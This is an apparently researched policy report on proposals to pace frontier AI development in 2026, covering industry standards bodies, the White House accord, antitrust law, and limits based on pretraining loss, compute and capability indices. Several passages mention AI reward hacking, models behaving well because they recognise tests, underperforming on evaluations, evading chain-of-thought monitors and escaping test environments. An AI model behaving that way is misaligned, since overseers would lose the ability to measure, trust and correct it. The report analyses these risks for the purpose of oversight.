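Common testing standards would go further. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI,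 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that report without having independently verified it.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of the same report, the plans include rules for reporting safety incidents, support for outside testing before release, and a system for certifying auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. The people it was considering as scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads METR, so the head of an evaluation organization could end up advising the body that certifies evaluators.

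The companies modelled the authority on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, and most brokers must join it to do business. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

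Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) comes close to a commitment to slow down if others do, but it states only what the company expects to do. If companies could verify each other's compliance, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this passage and Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

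The strongest agreements would require developers to stop work on a model. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume once they meet safety thresholds they set in advance.

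Frontier developers do not seem to have made such an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits, but in separate essays, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

### What employees and chief executives endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, calls for the means to slow automated AI research if needed, but does not ask anyone to stop or pause. The Decoder reports that the signatories include Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

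The statement shows wide support for a brake, but much less agreement about its form or who should control it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes the rules won't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

The chief executives' endorsements of Amodei's September essay were also less definite than they first appeared. OpenAI could keep Altman's promise on evaluators without its rivals' cooperation, and Musk's endorsement did not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded without endorsing the proposal, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers won't buy a dangerous product.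 That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. Zuckerberg said that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

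The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the accord's 308-word text uses "should" throughout, names no auditors, and sets no deadlines or penalties. The companies later added a deadline for hiring auditors. None of the accord's four parts limits how fast a company may develop AI.

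AI Central also claims that every signatory already had these controls. This is probably too generous, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given xAI an F for governance in July. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had publicly opposed an earlier plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry, according to 李. It is therefore broader than the three-company plan for a standards authority, but it commits its signatories to less than several of them had publicly supported that month.

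### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

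Competition law usually keeps rivals in a prisoner's dilemma on purpose, because customers then get lower prices and better products. A safety agreement differs because people outside the companies may also gain when the companies hold back, but a court might not take that benefit into account.

Felstead's main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that this competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by safety tests, because the possible harms of AI are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But the companies could spend years in court finding out, and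 if they lost, they might have to pay triple damages.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is less pessimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them, since it allows restrictions between rivals that are reasonably necessary for a larger, legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories made their position harder by talking about slowing down. He argues that if they had emphasised developing safety protocols together, slower releases would merely have been a consequence.

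The legal risk therefore depends heavily on what exactly the companies agree to do.

| Form of cooperation | Likely risk under US law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about cyberattacks | Low | US antitrust authorities have said that the law allows it |
| Each company deciding for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement between competitors |
| Developing common tests and safety protocols | Fairly low | Slower releases would be a side effect, and companies could still compete |
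| Each company making a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Medium | One company's failed test would still restrict its rivals' output |
| Companies promising each other to pause | High | A court could treat the promise as an illegal limit on output |

Common standards can also raise competition concerns if they stop a company from exceeding them. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that AI laboratories could face similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. An agreed standard is therefore legally safer if it sets a minimum that companies are free to exceed.

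Felstead points out that firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties make a formal pause more likely to work, but are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A company that adopts these measures to reassure its rivals may therefore help a plaintiff prove a case.

Developers might avoid some of this risk by responding to each other's actions without making an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pacing because each sees the other doing so. If an outside evaluator publishes evidence that one company has slowed down, a rival can decide independently whether to follow. This would probably be easier to defend in court than an agreement, but either company could stop pacing at any time.

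### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei wrote in September that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting.

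Amodei and Lehane may have been talking about different things. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while Lehane was talking about safety work more generally. Their positions are compatible if companies are allowed to develop tests together but need protection before they discuss slowing down. Some antitrust experts go further than Lehane and say that existing doctrines already allow companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks.

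A waiver from federal agencies might not be enough to protect companies. Felstead points out that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, and companies could also face private class actions. Hiscott and Hendrycks consider whether a clause in the White House accord about regular meetings between the companies could work like a waiver. The clause might show that federal officials approved of the meetings, but a voluntary accord doesn't change the Sherman Act. Congress would probably have to act to protect companies from every kind of plaintiff.

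The administration has shown little enthusiasm for helping. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence. He would therefore probably not welcome an agreement to release models less often.

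By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). The exemption goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, which makes the administration's suspicion easier to understand.

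A joint inquiry by the Justice Department and the FTC into collaboration between competitors may produce more useful guidance. Several organisations have asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between laboratories. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

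On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

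The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely almost entirely on public statements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait for one shows intent. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

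The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer warns that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between large companies control its safety.

The statements seem to be weak evidence that the companies agreed on a slower pace. Nobody named a date, a limit or a penalty, and all four companies kept releasing products. But the suit may still discourage cooperation, because a lawyer could reasonably advise a chief executive against publicly proposing a joint slowdown or asking whether one would be legal. The companies might then discuss a slowdown less, or discuss it in private, which would make it harder for the public to tell a safety agreement from ordinary collusion.

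### The charge that safety agreements protect the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but asks who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. He rejects rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and says their request for an exemption is a pretext for building a cartel.

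The companies would have a commercial reason to slow down together even if AI were safe, because each could spend less on the next model without losing customers to the others. When they called for restraint, Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Even if their leaders sincerely fear AI, an agreement to slow down could leave customers paying more for worse products.

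Safety standards can also keep competitors out. AI Central argues that the White House accord matches controls that large laboratories already have. The accord says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did this, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to pay for new audits and staff. The planned standards authority raises a similar concern, because its founders would help define which models count as "frontier". 李 reports that the working group expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers at first, though their models could become subject to the standards later. These developers could therefore be bound by rules they had no part in writing.

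Chinese developers would also have had no part in writing the rules. The state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's proposal to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware.

Defenders of safety rules can reply that a company may benefit from a rule that the public also needs. Fortune (2026) responded to Sacks's complaints about Amodei by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The charge is also stronger against some measures than others. Expensive audits for every developer would favour large companies. A limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give Cohere time to catch up. Such a limit could still hurt customers by delaying better products, but it would do little to protect the leaders' position.

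Felstead accepts that antitrust suspicion of agreements among rivals is well founded, and he opposes a general exemption for AI laboratories. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. These might include open membership, an outside body that decides when a pause begins and ends, and a ban on discussing prices or customers. Laboratories that wanted only safety would have little reason to object to them.

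### Whether the industry can police itself

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the AI industry design the system that will regulate it. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, and he thinks outside evaluators, common standards and coordination with China are potentially good ideas.

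Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. He responds to the comparison with bank examiners by noting that banks admit them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that power to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he worries that an evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If donors match Anthropic's salaries, he suspects they will be people with a large stake in the company.

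Some later evidence counts against Karpf's prediction. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, and in November it publicly doubted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Karpf also overstates his case when he says Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asked governments in the same essay to make evaluators compulsory.

But one unwelcome report doesn't show that the arrangement will last. Anthropic can still end it, and a researcher with a desk there may still hope for a job. So the replies don't refute Karpf's point that evaluators need legal power behind them. He cites Lina Khan, FTC chair under President Biden, who says the agency could already do much more to enforce existing law and hold AI companies liable for harm. According to AI Central, by late September the FTC was investigating several AI companies over how they contain their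 AI agents and disclose incidents.

Defenders of self-regulation can also point out that the government partly left the task to the industry. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. An industry body could at least develop tests and reporting rules that a legislature could later use. But lawmakers may treat its existence as a reason not to act, or copy rules that suit its founders. One person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by creating an organisation that doesn't solve the problem.

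A statute would meet Karpf's demand for outside authority and remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if the law required developers to stop at a specified capability threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy between competitors. Lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold that they could measure the same way at every company.

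## Finding a common limit that every developer can measure

A common limit must use a quantity that every developer can measure and that is hard to manipulate. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Anthropic replied that such a limit could block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. Both companies published figures that developers normally keep secret, so outsiders can work through the argument quantitatively.

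### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the loss shows how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the correct second token after reading the first, and so on. In words, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

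Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss and perplexity on text they kept out of the training data, because a model could score well on text it was trained on by memorising it.

### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code.

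| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The differences look small. Between GPT-3.5 and the recent model, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki thinks such improvements matter because pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and later training mostly brings them out. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the recent model began solving one after another. He thinks AI could produce a similar run of results in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field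 have often missed simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with that progress.

He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would then set the next limit. He also wants them to agree on how to test models in the 0.68–0.70 range before anyone uses them.

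The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks cover dangers that people have already thought of, such as help with a biological weapon. A limit on loss would also cover abilities that nobody is testing for. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, so there is no strong reason to choose 0.70 over, say, 0.72. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a similar point from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody predicted where each ability would fall on OpenAI's graph.

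Pachocki acknowledges four problems. Companies train on different data and measure loss on different texts, so their figures are not yet comparable. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since even a perfect model could not predict every choice a programmer makes.

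Because the minimum is unknown, it is hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. Suppose the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.60, an invented figure. GPT-4 would then be 0.31 above the minimum and the recent model 0.16 above it, so the gap roughly halved. A model at 0.68 would halve the gap again. That fall of 0.08 would represent about as much progress as the earlier fall of 0.15, so limits set at equal intervals would allow larger and larger increases in ability.

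### How quickly the loss is falling

Two days after the essay appeared, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

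At the new rate, a developer starting at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months and 0.68 in just over six. At the old rate, it would take about two years and nine months to reach 0.70. OpenAI may already be closer than this suggests, because the unreleased model has a lower loss than the released ones.

The acceleration may have a more ordinary cause than AI speeding up its own development. The forum user gw (2026) offers one such explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and could apply two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term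 research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

If gw is right, the loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, which would give developers more time to agree on a limit. But a slower decline wouldn't make a model with a loss of 0.70 any less capable, so the case for testing such models carefully doesn't depend on who or what caused the acceleration.

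Some of the change could also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects a measurement artefact, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the graph, but he is also concerned that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

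A new tokenizer can change a model's average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Suppose a model's negative log-probabilities for a file add up to 900. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If it cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, the loss is 1.00. A shared limit would therefore have to be set in loss per character, or require every developer to correct for the tokenizer in the same way.

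### Kaplan's reply

No other developer's losses were available when OpenAI published its own, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote that he was "responding in kind". OpenAI's disclosure thus led a rival to match it within two weeks, without a law or an agreement.

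Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit, above all because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his supporting figures, which compare each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A hypothetical agreement might have barred developers from ever going below a loss of 0.88.

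| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score | Under a limit of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The limit has the same weakness when applied to Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

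Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all its progress in that period came from later training. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level would have stopped GPT-4.5 but otherwise done almost nothing to slow OpenAI until 2026.

However, Kaplan's figures also give Pachocki some support. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss of the two, scored 10 points higher. It might have become more capable than o3 if OpenAI had given it the same training. Loss may therefore be a fair guide to how capable a developer could make a model, even though it is a poor guide to how capable the finished model is. A limit meant to prevent surprises has to account for both what a model can already do and what further training could add.

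Kaplan also worries that companies unable to improve pretraining would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where faulty training environments can teach a model to chase rewards in harmful ways, as Anthropic found in an experiment with 80 such environments. Anthropic's larger recent models also behaved slightly better in its automated tests, with misalignment scores (lower is better) falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If more pretraining caused this improvement, a limit on loss could make models less safe. But Kaplan cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, so the larger ones may have behaved better only because they recognised these.

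### Cheating and stored-up progress

The AI Futures Project considered a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

They worry that a company could train a very capable model that only appears to have a high loss. For example, it could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of 0, and since the negative logarithm of 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. That trick would be easy to notice, but others might be hard to tell apart from ordinary research. A company might change its tokenizer, train its model to predict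 several tokens at once, or add data that makes the model worse at predicting the test text.

Larsen and colleagues think skilled auditors could catch many of these tricks by reading the training code and data. Auditors could also briefly train the model to bring out any ability the company had hidden. This would require more access than METR's team has at Anthropic, where the evaluators usually can't see the models' architecture.

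The larger problem, in their view, is overhang, meaning progress a company has made but is not yet using. A limit on loss stops companies from training better base models, but they can keep discovering better ways to train them. Suppose a limit holds the loss at 0.76 for six months while research continues at its recent pace. When the limit ends, the next model could have a loss of about 0.68, skipping the levels in between. A company could also break the agreement and quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit, and a thief could give the unused discoveries to a developer that never signed.

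Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, because a delay is harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents. Companies could also raise the limit gradually, so that the burst never happens. Larsen and colleagues are less worried by two of Pachocki's caveats. They argue that an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test text, and that the lack of a link to practical tasks matters little if it is already clear that AI development should slow down now.

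They disagree with Pachocki on how far AI can advance without better pretraining. They find it plausible that further training could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit. They would therefore add restrictions on other kinds of progress, and would support the proposal much more strongly if it also limited research on better pretraining methods.

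Another option is to limit how much computing power a company may use to make its AI more capable, which is the quantity varied in Gan's model of three racing laboratories. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capabilities research as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) aims to provide a definition that prevents this. It counts doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing a dangerous one. It exempts work that uses little computing power, along with narrow kinds of safety research and product development. Auditors could drop these exemptions if they were too hard to apply. This limit also creates an overhang, because a company could move its computing power back to capabilities research as soon as the limit ended.

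### Other quantities that developers could limit

Lawmakers have usually relied on training compute, the number of calculations a company uses to train a model. Compute is easy to define, and a company knows roughly how much it will need before it starts. But Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more pretraining would make models more capable, just as companies were turning to other methods. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. A limit at that level would not have affected most of the company's releases that year.

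One advantage of loss over compute is that it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, prefers loss because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

Capability indices measure the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning, but their scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2, with a range from 153.7 to 159.7. The best score rose by about 8.6 points in the seven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, so at that rate the six-point range covers nearly five months of progress. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether such a model had crossed a limit of 156.

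The result also depends on which tests the index includes. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Progress on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not speed up, possibly because companies had not trained their models for those conditions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that indices and benchmarks greatly overestimate how well AI handles real research, which is messier than tasks a computer can mark. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted.

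Companies usually want high scores. *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could train on tasks similar to those in a well-known test whose task descriptions are public. A limit would reverse this incentive, and a company might avoid such training or teach its model to do badly. Evaluators would have to train and prompt the model themselves to find out what it could do. They would also need to test unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models in the data raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

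A limit could instead depend on how much AI contributes to its own development, which is closest to the danger that Pachocki and Kaplan both want to avoid. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this contribution, along with how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and took some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In one week in July, 6% of the computing power for that work went to safety.

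A limit on AI-led research depends on how it defines leading a project, because a company could stay under it by leaving a person nominally in charge. The gains from using AI are also hard to measure. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without AI. METR later estimated that the pace of progress in capabilities had only doubled. These figures measure different things, but a limit would have to be based on one of them.

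An index doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that progress has sped up but not why. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could be the same one-time gain that OpenAI got earlier from training models to reason, though many people attribute it to AI doing research.

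| Measure | What it misses | How a developer could game it | Whether it compares across companies | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Reinforcement learning and other later training | Change the tokenizer, the data or the training method so that a capable model predicts the test text badly | Only with a shared secret text and a correction for tokenizers | An auditor who can run the base model and read the training code and data |
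| Training compute | Better algorithms and data | Leave some stages of training out of the count | Fairly well, if all companies count the same stages | An auditor with the company's computer records |
| Capability index | Abilities outside the tests, and much real research | Avoid training for the tests, or teach the model to underperform | Fairly well, but with a margin of several points | Any evaluator for released models, but only one with inside access for the rest |
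| Share of research led by AI | How much the research achieves | Keep a person nominally in charge | Poorly, until companies agree on what "led" means | An embedded evaluator who can read work records and talk to staff |

Loss has a practical advantage not shown in the table, which is that a company can watch it fall during pretraining and stop before it reaches the limit. The company gets capability scores only later, when it has already paid for the model and has a strong reason to argue that it should be allowed to use it.

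### Combining measures and moving the limit

According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine capability indices with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successors. He does not want to replace loss with another single number. Pachocki's proposal also includes "other measurements", so their positions are closer than their exchange may suggest.

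A double limit would remove the anomaly in Kaplan's example. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 145, whichever came first, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 and o3 but not GPT-4o or o1. A company could no longer avoid the limit by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But it would have to let auditors examine both the base model and the finished one.

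Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and suggested using the White House accord to discuss common limits. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed an evolving limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which companies would adjust as safety improved. Developers can't define such a limit by loss alone, because loss has no fixed relation to what people can do. They could use tests that compare AI with human experts, but these become harder to design and mark once AI is better than the experts. Without a designated verifier, each company would be tempted to claim that safety had improved and raise the limit.

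Developers may find it harder to agree on the milestone for moving the limit than on the number. Pachocki's example requires a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when asked to. But he thinks separate monitoring models can still help detect specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers make them more capable as the models they monitor improve. A developer that accepted Kaplan's view could decide it was ready to pass a limit while one that accepted Pachocki's was still waiting.

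## Rules set by governments

Developers may fail to agree on a common limit, and competition law may stop them from trying. A government can impose one instead. If the law makes every developer wait two months before using a new model for research, a developer that would have waited anyway no longer falls behind. But the law protects a careful company only from rivals that are subject to it, and only if those rivals would lose more by breaking the rule than by following it.

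### Making companies follow their own plans

California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and requires the developer to follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and the state's Attorney General enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must have a framework that describes their capability thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from internal use of their models. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version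 and its reasons within 30 days.

These companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

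SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The law firm Steptoe notes that the final law left out the outside audits and "kill switch" included in earlier proposals.

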